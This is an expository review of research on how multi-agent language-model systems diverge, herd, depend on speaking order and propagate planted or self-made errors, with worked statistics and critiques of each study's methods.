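To compare two committees, the researchers averaged the five agents' preferences in each committee after every round. Suppose one committee's averages for options A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The Euclidean distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. Twenty versions form 190 pairs, and D(t) is the mean distance over all pairs after round t.

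The divergence slope λ comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) over rounds 3 to 20:

ln D(t) ≈ constant + λt

A slope of 0.05, for instance, means that the distance grows by about 5% per round.

D(t) also has a maximum, 0.99, which 20 committees reach when they split as evenly as possible among the three options (7–7–6) and each is completely certain. The mean distance can therefore grow fivefold only if it starts below 0.2, and it cannot double if it starts at 0.5. A small slope may mean that the committees agree or that they were already far apart by round 3, so any report of the slope should include the starting distance.

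#### Measuring changes in the decision

Decision fragility describes the end of the discussion:

decision fragility = 1 − (versions that end in the most common decision / all versions)

A fragility of 0.60 means that when a case is worded 20 ways, 12 of the discussions end in a recommendation other than the most common one.

That is close to the worst possible result. With three options and 20 versions, at least seven must agree, so fragility can't exceed 0.65. A committee that picked at random each time would score about 0.56 on average. The margin of error is also wide with only 20 versions. If they were a random sample of all possible rewordings, a share of eight in 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 22% to 61%.

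The two measures can disagree. Suppose each committee recommends the option with the highest average preference. Two committees with average preferences of (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) and (0.34, 0.36, 0.30) are only 0.03 apart but recommend different options. Two others with average preferences of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are 0.49 apart but both recommend A. High fragility may therefore mean that the wording changed the committees' preferences a lot, or that the options were already nearly tied.

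In the experiment, the discussions diverged over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. The difference starts inside the model, before any agent writes anything. In their later audit, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai found that the mean distance between the model's internal states for reworded prompts rose from 0.17 at the first layer to 6.70 at layer 27. They didn't adjust for the scale of each layer, so the rise may partly reflect larger values in later layers.

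### Identical committees on commercial services

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim also ran committees through commercial APIs. In these runs, they repeated the same discussion about 20 times at temperature 0 without rewording the case. The differences between runs therefore came from the API services, and D(t) here is the mean distance between reruns.

They varied whether the agents had roles (chair, welfare, rights, equity and security) and whether the agents all ran on GPT-4.1-mini or on a mixture of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The slopes below are for one health scenario. From round 3 to round 20, the fitted distance grows by a factor of e^(17λ).

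| Committee | Divergence slope | Growth in distance over 17 rounds | Rounds needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times | 31 |
| Same model, roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times | 13 |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times | 7 |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times | 13 |

Roles and mixed models each raised the slope, but together they raised it less than mixed models did alone. If the two effects had added up, the slope would have been 0.127 and the distance would have grown 8.6 times. Adding roles made a uniform committee less stable but a mixed one more stable, so a designer can't predict a committee's stability by judging each feature separately. The mixed committees also depended on four companies' servers, which may differ in how much they vary from run to run.

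#### Removing the chair and shortening the memory

To find out which role mattered most, the researchers removed the role instructions one at a time. In the health scenario, removing the chair's instructions lowered the slope the most. Removing them also lowered the slope in scenarios on immigration, climate, speech and AI governance, although the effect was clear only for immigration and health. If the chair's instructions made no difference, the slope would still fall in all four of the further scenarios about one time in 16 by chance, so the evidence for a general effect is modest.

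The other change shortened the agents' memory window, which usually holds 15 arguments, or the last three rounds of a five-agent discussion. Cutting it to three arguments, less than one round, reduced the divergence in all four scenarios tested. Cutting it to a single argument also lowered the slope in the two scenarios where this was tried, immigration and climate.

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim see this as support for a feedback loop in which differences grow because agents keep rereading and answering earlier arguments. The result fits that explanation, but there is a simpler one. Agents with less to read may change their minds less in every run, which would keep any two runs closer together. Agents could also still see information about the committee in the state table after the arguments had dropped out of view, so even the shortest window didn't isolate them from one another.

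### Growth without chaos

A positive slope shows amplification, but chaos would also require exponential growth, which the four slopes can't establish.

If two committees' preferences each take a step of similar size in a random direction every round, starting from the first, the distance between them grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. This growth does not depend on how far apart they already are. Fitting the logarithm of that distance over rounds 3 to 20 gives a slope of 0.051, close to the 0.0541 and 0.0519 measured for the two committees with roles. If the distance instead grows by the same amount every round, the slope is 0.102, which is higher than any of the four measured values.

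Random wandering or steady drift could therefore produce slopes of this size without any exponential growth. The shape of the curve is more informative than the slope, because exponential growth gets steeper over time while random wandering flattens out. But with only 17 rounds and a ceiling of about 1, the two are hard to tell apart. The slope works best as an index for comparing committees that start at similar distances.

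In the rewording experiment, the scenario is part of every prompt, so five agents over 20 rounds read it 100 times. The changed wording therefore affects the committee throughout the discussion, whereas in the textbook example of chaos the two runs differ only at the start. If one version makes an agent lean slightly more towards option A each time it reads the case, two committees given different versions will diverge even if their members never read one another's arguments.

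For comparison, researchers could reword the case only in the first round and then restore the original text. They could also give the same 20 wordings to five agents that write as much as the committee but can't see one another's messages. If the distance grew faster for the committee than for the isolated agents, the exchange of messages would be the likely cause.

Part of the fragility certainly comes from the individual models. Their one-shot judgments, made without discussion, also vary with the wording, though often less. A committee's fragility is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also measures a single agent's fragility on the same wordings.

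The questions had no correct answers, and the researchers didn't score the quality of the recommendations. A committee may give the same poor recommendation under all 20 wordings, and one whose recommendation changes may be facing a close call. Wasson and colleagues point out that people also reverse some moral choices when the order or framing changes. Still, whoever drafts the case can influence the recommendation without meaning to, which is a problem for operators.

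The controlled experiment used a single model with 7 billion parameters from 2024, and the uniform committees on commercial services used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Much stronger models may react less to a synonym than these did. The small effect of paraphrasing on Claude Opus 4.5 is some evidence for this, but that result comes from questions that had correct answers and were answered without discussion.

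### Tests with stronger models

The closest thing to a replication on stronger models is *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets three points, but if only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets none. Each agent had a persona, a short text describing its strategic character, and the researchers changed only how they presented this text.

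When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain persona and 23.0% with a descriptive one. Ye and colleagues then measured the effect of the same change on a single agent playing against four fixed strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, choosing at random, and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The average effect was 27 percentage points, compared with 75 when two agents played each other.

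Interaction thus increased sensitivity by 48 points for GPT-5.2 (95% confidence interval 33 to 62), 46 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 29 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's sensitivity by nine points.

This tests interaction more directly than the committee study does, because it compares the same change with and without a second agent. But the comparison is biased towards finding amplification. Three of the four fixed strategies ignore what the agent does, so they can't respond to a defection by defecting. Tit-for-tat alone would be a fairer baseline. The two agents in a game also have matching personas, so the new presentation affects both players instead of one. And a descriptive persona may suggest more about how to behave than a plain one does, so it is less obviously harmless than a screened paraphrase.

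Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents over 15 rounds, writing the personas either as bullet points or as prose. They measured how strongly agents interacted with others who shared their views, on a correlation scale. Changing the persona format shifted this measure by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 agents but by only 0.002 with Claude Haiku 4.5, even though the two models had been about equally sensitive to it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model's stability in one kind of interaction therefore does not reliably predict its stability in another.

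A longer experiment found that agents can also recover from much larger disturbances. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), agents talked for 200 rounds while the researchers periodically added unrelated passages to their prompts. Each passage shifted the conversation temporarily, but it then returned to the same narrow range of content. The passages never entered the agents' stored memory, so they disappeared from the prompt afterwards, whereas a policy committee rereads its reworded scenario in every round. The researchers measured how varied the agents' writing was, but agents can change their recommendations while staying on the same topics.

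## Speaking order, early answers and herding

If later speakers in a committee tend to follow earlier ones, a chance early answer can decide the outcome, and a second committee with different early answers may reach a different one. The same can happen in large populations whose agents never talk but can see how many others chose each option.

### Pólya's urn

The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple model of this process in the 1920s. An urn holds one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each draw resembles an agent's choice of answer, where the probability of choosing an answer is proportional to how often others have already chosen it.

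On average, the share of red balls never changes. If r of the n balls are red, the expected share after the next draw is:

(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale: its expected next value always equals its present value.

Individual urns nevertheless end up with very different shares of red. After one draw, the urn is either one-third or two-thirds red. After two draws, the share is a quarter, a half or three quarters, each with probability one third. In the long run, the share settles at a value equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so in half of all urns one colour ends up with more than three quarters of the balls.

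Most of this spread comes from the first few draws. After n draws, the variance of the share across urns is n / (12(n + 2)), which approaches 1/12 as n grows. The first draw produces a third of the final variance, the first two produce half, and the first ten produce 83%. By the hundredth draw, one more ball moves the share by less than a percentage point.

If an urn starts with 50 red and 50 blue balls, the final share of red balls has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, compared with 29 for the urn that starts with two balls. Agents with firm opinions of their own correspond to the fuller urn.

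The urn does not amplify an existing difference on average. If two urns differ in their first draw, their expected shares of a given color are two thirds and one third, and this gap stays the same however many draws follow. Urns spread apart because each draw adds chance variation that later draws don't cancel.

### Why discussion may not improve answers on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) applies the same mathematics to committees whose agents all answer at once, read one another's answers and then answer again. In the model, each agent holds a number for every option, which works like the number of balls of one colour. The agent chooses an option with a probability equal to that option's share of the total. After each round, it adds one to an option's number for every agent that chose that option, including itself.

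Let p be an agent's belief in the correct answer, meaning the correct option's share of its total. The theorem has a symmetry condition: the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads must equal its own. If so, then:

expected belief after the next round = current belief

To prove this, suppose the agent's numbers add up to S and it reads m answers. If the expected number of correct answers among them is mp, the agent's expected new belief is (Sp + mp) / (S + m) = p. This condition holds when identical agents all read one another. It fails if, for example, an agent reads only better-informed agents.

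Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the correct option and 2 for a wrong one, a belief of 0.6. On average, three of the five answers are correct, which makes the counts 6 and 4 and leaves the belief at 0.6. But there is an 8% chance that all five answers are correct, which raises the belief to 0.8, and a 1% chance that all are wrong, which lowers it to 0.3. The next round starts from the new value. After many rounds, the final belief still averages 0.6, but it has a standard deviation of about 0.17 between runs.

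The theorem concerns only the average over many runs, so it allows large differences between them. It also doesn't require the agents to sample their answers at random. In a committee that uses greedy decoding, the wording of the case or the speaking order can determine the early answers, as may have happened in the study that reworded a policy scenario 20 ways.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction with five agents on seven benchmarks and found that the agents' mean accuracy barely changed from round to round. Discussion also did worse than a simple vote on the agents' first answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote was right 76.9% of the time on average, compared with 73.8% after two rounds in which all agents read one another's answers and 70.5% after five.

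One of these benchmarks doesn't fit the theorem well. On simple arithmetic, the vote's accuracy fell from 99% without discussion to 67% after five rounds, well below the 81% that a single agent scored. A drop that large suggests the agents moved towards wrong answers, which can't happen on average if they only count answers symmetrically.

### How a committee could drift towards the truth

Several groups have replied that a committee can do better if something breaks the symmetry. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that agents attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer and give confident answers more weight. If correct answers carry an average weight of 8 and wrong ones 5, agents that are right 60% of the time give the correct option about 71% of the total weight. The expected belief in the correct answer then rises from round to round. The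 proof assumes that confident answers are more often correct. Because language models tend to be overconfident, Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report better-calibrated confidence.

Their second proposal is to start the discussion from more varied answers. They sample ten answers and keep five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one starting answer was correct from 79% to 91%. The later rounds are still a martingale.

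This selection wouldn't help if the agents only counted answers. If seven of ten sampled answers are correct and the other three are wrong in different ways, the selected five contain all three wrong answers and at most two correct ones. The correct share falls from 70% to 40% or less, and would stay there on average if the debate were a martingale. The theoretical result avoids this problem by assuming that more distinct starting answers never reduce the chance of success. In practice, accuracy rose on most benchmarks, so the agents were probably judging the arguments as well as counting answers.

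The gains were modest. With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.2% on school mathematics, compared with 90.8% for a simple vote and 84.7% for ordinary discussion. On a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 36.1%, 33.5% and 33.9%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, also from January, add a private critique to the model. After reading the others, each agent adds some weight of its own to the options it finds convincing. The expected change in belief per round is then:

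advantage of the critique / (weight accumulated so far + weight added this round)

The advantage is positive if the critique favours the correct answer more strongly than the agent's current belief does. If the advantage is 0.3, the agent starts with a total weight of 5, and each round adds 6, the expected gains in the first three rounds are 0.027, 0.018 and 0.013. The gains shrink as the accumulated weight grows, so the total gain rises only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

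Meanwhile the agents' answers become more alike, so the final vote is less useful. If the correlation between answers is ρ, N agents are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7. Liu and colleagues think these two effects explain why committees often improve at first and then get worse. To strengthen the critique, they train a model to judge between pairs of its own solutions, which often reach different answers.

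A reply from October 2026, *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues), changes the structure instead. One agent leads and consults another only when the token probabilities in the leader's answer indicate uncertainty. The symmetry condition then generally fails, so the theorem no longer applies. This alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. The proof of improvement also assumes that the consulted agent is sometimes right and that reading a right answer helps the leader.

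All these methods depend on agents drifting towards a correct answer. They could make runs more alike on a mathematics problem, but a policy question has no such answer. A bias that all agents share also causes drift, and it would make runs agree on the same poor answer.

### Herding in large populations

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) includes the comparison group that the rewording study lacked, agents that can't see one another's choices. It repeats with agents the 2006 Music Lab study, in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people download unfamiliar songs in several separate online "worlds". Some participants could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song.

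In the new version, 48 freshly generated songs consisted only of a title and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. It read the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Hashemi and colleagues ran 13 models separately under three conditions:

- In one independent world of 1,440 agents, nobody saw any recommendations.
- In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order.
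- In eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

The first outcome was inequality, measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs receive the same number of recommendations and close to 1 if one song receives nearly all of them. Across the models, it averaged 0.45 in the independent worlds, 0.71 under weak influence and 0.79 under strong influence.

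The second measure was unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds, taken over all pairs of worlds and all songs. If a song gets 10% of the recommendations in one world and 2% in another, the difference is 8 percentage points. Unpredictability was close to zero when agents chose independently, because individual variation averages out over hundreds of agents. It rose in every model once agents could see the counts. Since the model, songs and instructions stayed the same, this is stronger evidence that interaction makes runs diverge than the committee experiments provide.

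To see how much the first choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues correlated the recommendations of the first 30 agents in each world with those of all later agents. They also correlated each song's popularity with its popularity in the independent world, which indicates the model's preference for the song without outside influence. The table gives both correlations.

| Population | Independent popularity, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent popularity, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
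|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (2006) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

A high correlation with the first 30 agents' choices could mean that early and late agents liked the same songs. The gap between that correlation and the correlation with independent popularity is therefore more informative. It was largest for the small Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, where later choices correlated almost perfectly with those of the first 30 agents (0.998) but only weakly with independent popularity (0.118).

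Human herds tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, choices in the later half matched independent popularity better than those in the earlier half. The rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. In the model populations, the change went in both directions and averaged about zero under strong influence. These populations might still have corrected their early choices over a longer sequence.

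Models without built-in reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as humans. The reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than humans on average, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less so under strong influence. Across the 13 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be less unpredictable (rank correlations of about −0.7). The strongest models of late 2026 may therefore herd less on this task, although the more capable models in the experiment didn't reliably correct themselves either.

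The comparison with humans is only approximate. People listened to real songs, chose how many to hear and downloaded them, whereas each agent had to read exactly four sets of lyrics. Letting agents preview 12 songs reduced the herding but didn't remove it. Each population used a single model. Its agents saw only numbers, but a committee member reads arguments, which might make it follow others more or less readily.

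### What changes when another agent speaks first

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, September 2026) is the most direct test of speaking order. Each committee had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds at temperature 0, with the stronger agent either first or last in every round. The majority of their last answers decided the result. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions.

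They measured influence on the roughly 45% of questions where the two sides had given different answers when working alone and the committee adopted one of the two. When the stronger agent spoke last, the committee adopted its answer substantially less often and was less accurate.

The effect depends on more than who speaks first. When the stronger agent speaks last, its two colleagues may already agree with each other, but when it speaks first, it has no earlier answers to contend with. The effect might be smaller in a committee of three equally capable agents with three different opinions. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which later answers had more influence. That experiment rearranged answers that agents had already written independently, so the order could affect only how agents weighed the answers, whereas speaking first influences what the other agents write.

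Other experiments differ on whether the first speaker's advantage lasts. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that opened a two-sided debate won significantly more than half the time, whichever side it argued. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debated in all six possible orders. Early in the debate, attitudes leaned right if the Republican spoke first and left if the Democrat did, and the effect was statistically significant for abortion, climate change and gun violence. By the closing remarks, attitudes tended to be the same whether a neutral or an opinionated agent had opened. Each agent may have returned to its position because it had a fixed political role, which an agent answering a science question lacks.

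Speaking first can also lead an agent to disclose more than later speakers do. In *CalBench* (2026), the agents' task is to arrange meetings without revealing more of their calendars than necessary. The first speaker scored 4.71 on a measure of excess disclosure, and later speakers scored 3.78. The order had much less effect on the quality of the resulting schedule.

In a physics experiment reported in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (August 2026), Li, Huo and Johnson connected two copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, for 200 rounds and varied which copies read the other's messages. At a temperature of 0.01, failed replies (type D) made up about 4% of a copy's output when it ran alone. When only one copy read the other's messages, its share of failed replies rose to about 25%, while the sender's hardly changed. When both read each other's messages,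 both shares rose.

A recording from a third copy had about the same effect as a live partner, so the change didn't require feedback between the two copies. Giving the listener more of its own earlier text had little effect. Li, Huo and Johnson also sent GPT-2 five fixed questions in two orders. It gave the answer that vaccines are bad when that question came last, after four questions about hurting people, and the opposite answer when it came first. This is a single example from a model not trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers, so it illustrates an effect of message order but doesn't indicate how large the effect is in current agents.

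### Agreement within a run and agreement across runs

Much research reports that groups of agents converge. This need not contradict the evidence on herding, because convergence can mean either that the agents within a run come to agree with one another or that separate runs arrive at the same answer. If 100 committees all end unanimously, 50 for option A and 50 for option B, agreement within runs is perfect, but two committees picked at random agree only about half the time.

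In the martingale model, more agreement within runs even implies less agreement across them. Let p₀ be the initial belief, the same in all runs, and p the belief that a run has reached later. Then:

p₀(1 − p₀) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between runs

The left side never changes. The first term on the right measures how much agents within a run still disagree. In Pólya's urn, it falls from 0.25 to 0.167, and the variance between urns rises by the same amount, from 0 to 0.083. If every run ended in unanimity, the variance between runs would be the full 0.25.

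Naming games show a stronger version of this. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), published in August, up to 150 agents try to settle on a word. In each step, a speaker proposes a word from its list to a random listener. If the listener says yes, both delete all their other words. If it says no, it adds the word to its own list unless it is already there. For two competing words, A and B, the model reduces to one equation:

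rate of change of A's lead = (z / 2) × (3π − 2φ − 1) × A's lead

Here A's lead is the share of agents that know only A minus the share that know only B, and z is the share that know both. A listener accepts a word it already knows with probability π and an unknown word with probability φ. If the expression in brackets is positive, a small lead grows in proportion to its size until one word wins. This is amplification in the strict sense, which does not occur in the urn. The equation treats both words alike, so a slight early lead for B would grow in the same way, and different runs can each reach agreement on a different word.

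De Nobili and colleagues report that three small models always reached consensus. But at a temperature of 0.05, Phi-3 still had about seven competing words after 90,000 steps and didn't settle on one within the simulation's 175,000 steps. The researchers studied how quickly a population agrees, not which word wins. They cite earlier work in which populations of agents developed collective biases, and such a bias could make one word win more often than chance.

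Better evidence for agreement across runs would be a fixed point to which agents return wherever they start. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, a paper from June, looked for one in groups of three agents that diagnosed a disease from its symptoms. Each agent gave probabilities for several diseases, read one neighbour's answer and revised its own over five rounds. They modelled the revision as:

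new opinion = old opinion − α × (old opinion − neighbour's opinion) − β × (old opinion − anchor)

The anchor is the agent's own hidden belief, and α and β are the strengths of the two pulls. Averaging opinions alone cannot move a probability outside the agents' starting range. But in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above every starting value. This happened in 23% of runs with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

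Anchors would damp early differences. The fitted β was about 0.34 for Llama. If every agent in one run starts 0.2 higher than its counterpart in another run with the same anchors, the gap shrinks by about 34% per round, to about 0.025 after five rounds.

Most of the evidence that runs share anchors comes from one model, Llama. Pokharel and Dantu fitted the anchors to two runs of a case and used them to predict the changes of opinion in a third. The predictions explained 44% of the variance for Llama. They explained 8% for Qwen, no more than simple averaging did, and for gpt-oss they were worse than predicting the average change every time. Final opinions lay within the range of the fitted anchors in 60% to 74% of runs, depending on the model, but this is weak support because the researchers had fitted the anchors to those same runs. A stable anchor also needn't be correct. The Llama groups,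 which the anchor model fitted best, favoured the right disease in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

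## Following a planted error through a pipeline

A pipeline that reports a company's costs has a right answer, which a committee debating a policy often lacks. Researchers can therefore plant a known mistake in the pipeline and follow it. They run the task twice and, in one run, change a single statement in one message, such as a date or an amount. They then compare every later message with its counterpart in the unchanged run. Each later agent may copy the mistake, build on it, drop it or correct it.

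Without exact replay, a tester should also compare some unchanged runs with each other to see how much they differ anyway.

An agent that receives different facts should reach a different conclusion, so a fall in accuracy after a planted error doesn't show that a pipeline lacks local stability. To separate the effect of the false fact from the effect of changed wording, a tester can add a third run that rewords the original sentence but keeps its facts. If rewording changes the final answer in 5% of cases and a false figure changes it in 30%, about 25 of those 30 points come from the falsehood.

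### From compounding to repair

The simplest model of errors in a chain is the rule already applied to longer tasks, in which every one of n steps has to succeed. If each does so with probability p, then:

probability of success = pⁿ

If each step has a 99% chance of success, the chance that the whole chain succeeds falls to 50% after 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, this takes 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states that this calculation assumes every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that no later step repairs a mistake.

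Adding repair changes the prediction a good deal. Suppose a claim is either sound or false. At each stage, an agent corrupts a sound claim with probability c and repairs a false one with probability r. The share of false claims then changes as follows:

new false share = (1 − r) × old false share + c × (1 − old false share)

The share levels off at c / (c + r), where repairs balance new errors. With c = 0.05 and r = 0.20, that is 20%. The table compares this case with a pipeline that never repairs anything and one that starts from a planted error.

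| Stages | False share without repair | False share with repair | Chance that a planted error leaves the claim false, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% | 20% |

The gap between the last two columns is the effect of the planted error. It equals (1 − c − r)ⁿ, which here is 0.75ⁿ, so it halves about every 2.4 stages. If the two rates were swapped, so that each stage corrupted 20% of sound claims and repaired 5% of false ones, the planted error would fade just as fast, but 80% of the pipeline's claims would end up false. Testers therefore need to know how often the unchanged runs are wrong as well as how fast the planted error fades.

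The model still assumes that c and r stay constant. In a real pipeline, a mistake may become harder to repair as later agents rewrite it, or it may make further mistakes more likely.

### How a false figure turns into a finding

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, August 2026) describes four states that a hallucination passes through: raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible.

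In their illustration, a researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses this figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3% in a year. A writer agent describes the rise as "significant cost headwinds" and attributes it to disrupted supply chains. A reviewer agent, which has no source documents, finds the report consistent and approves it. A rise of 8.3% implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so with the true figure costs would have fallen by about 4%, and the writer agent has explained an increase that didn't happen.

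Each agent in this pipeline receives only the previous agent's text, without sources or any indication of confidence. A reader can check the raw figure against a company filing, but has to reverse the calculation to check the growth rate. A sentence about supply chains gives the reader little reason to suspect a wrong number.

Singh and Pawar built the pipeline with GPT-4o-mini and gave it 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. After the researcher agent wrote its text, a script planted 346 false figures in it, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. Two checkers then examined the text at each stage. GPT-4o judged it without the correct answers, and a program compared its numbers with the correct ones. The table shows the share of planted errors they found.

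| Text written by | GPT-4o judge | Number-matching program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The biggest drop occurs when the analyst turns figures into calculations. Plausible errors are also harder to detect. When Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's text to other models, the models found 71–98% of the false percentages but only 49–86% of the false dollar amounts. A large company's costs could easily be 15% higher than they are, so a model without the filing has little evidence that the figure is wrong.

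Singh and Pawar conclude that 23.7% of the errors survived undetected in the final report. That may be too high, because they calculate the percentage at every stage out of all 346 errors. An error still counted as undetected if an agent had dropped the false figure and left the checkers nothing to find. In a second experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role and no checks between agents, many false figures disappeared. The share still present fell from 96.8% after the researcher to 92.2%, then to 65.9% after the writer and finally to 60.7%. This count seems to depend on finding the false figure itself, so it could miss an error in a report that drops the figure but keeps a growth rate calculated from it.

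The paper's transition probabilities, 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, are the miss rates of automatic checks that Singh and Pawar placed after the researcher, the analyst and the writer. They are easy to mistake for the rates at which agents pass on an error. Multiplying the miss rates predicts that 10.6% of errors would survive all the checks, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that agents had reformatted or rounded.

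A more basic problem with the multiplication is that it treats the checks as independent. The check after the researcher caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. The other two therefore caught about five of the roughly 85 errors that check had missed. Independent checks with the same miss rates would have caught 89.4% in total. The three checks used the same method, so when one missed a wrong figure, the others usually did too.

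### A chain in which errors became rarer

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, June 2026) reports nearly the opposite. The researchers had chains of two or three agents answer questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported). In 250 three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

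They also matched claims between consecutive agents to see what became of them:

| What happened to the claim | Share of transitions |
|---|---|
| An agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed false | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| An agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| An agent distorted or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| An agent changed its meaning | 1.6% |

Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly over the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Some of the improvement in the hallucination score therefore came from the agents saying less, which removed some true statements along with the false ones.

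The order of the models may exaggerate the improvement. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for the first position to the last digit, and Llama-3-70B's matches the average for the third. GPT-5.3 must therefore always have gone first and Llama third, so the fall in the score may reflect the change of model as well as revision.

Jamshidi and colleagues also ran the three models in all six possible orders, which helps to separate the effect of position from the effect of the model. The final score was 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 wrote last, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote first, and 0.263 or 0.271 when Llama wrote last. A little over half of the improvement is therefore associated with a later place in the chain, and the rest with the switch from GPT-5.3 to Llama.

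Even so, these agents repaired far more than Singh and Pawar's did, and much of the difference is probably because they could see more. They had the original question and every earlier answer, so they could go back to the question when an answer looked wrong. The topics were also textbook knowledge, which a second model may know even if the first one slipped. An analyst agent that receives only a colleague's summary lacks that context, and it is unlikely to remember what a particular company spent in a particular year.

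The kinds of error also differ. Jamshidi and colleagues measured mistakes that the models made themselves, which another model may not make. Singh and Pawar chose the size of their errors and didn't test changes of less than 15% in amounts, which might be harder to notice. Neither repair rate applies to pipelines in general. A pipeline that passes on short summaries without sources is closer to the financial experiment, while one in which every agent can reread the task is closer to the experiment on textbook topics.

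### When earlier mistakes cause new ones

Under the compounding rule, a mistake has no influence on the next step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning and almost no knowledge. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number. Each turn, it receives one word and must add that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

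Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy declined as the conversation went on. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give roughly the same chance.

To test whether the longer context explained the decline, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, most of the decline in the largest models disappeared. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less susceptible to it. The researchers suspect that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes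 contains another mistake.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

Sinha and colleagues also read through failed runs from three benchmarks to see whether agents have the same problem. They estimate that 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld (a set of simulated household tasks) and 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because judging whether a step is a mistake is partly subjective.

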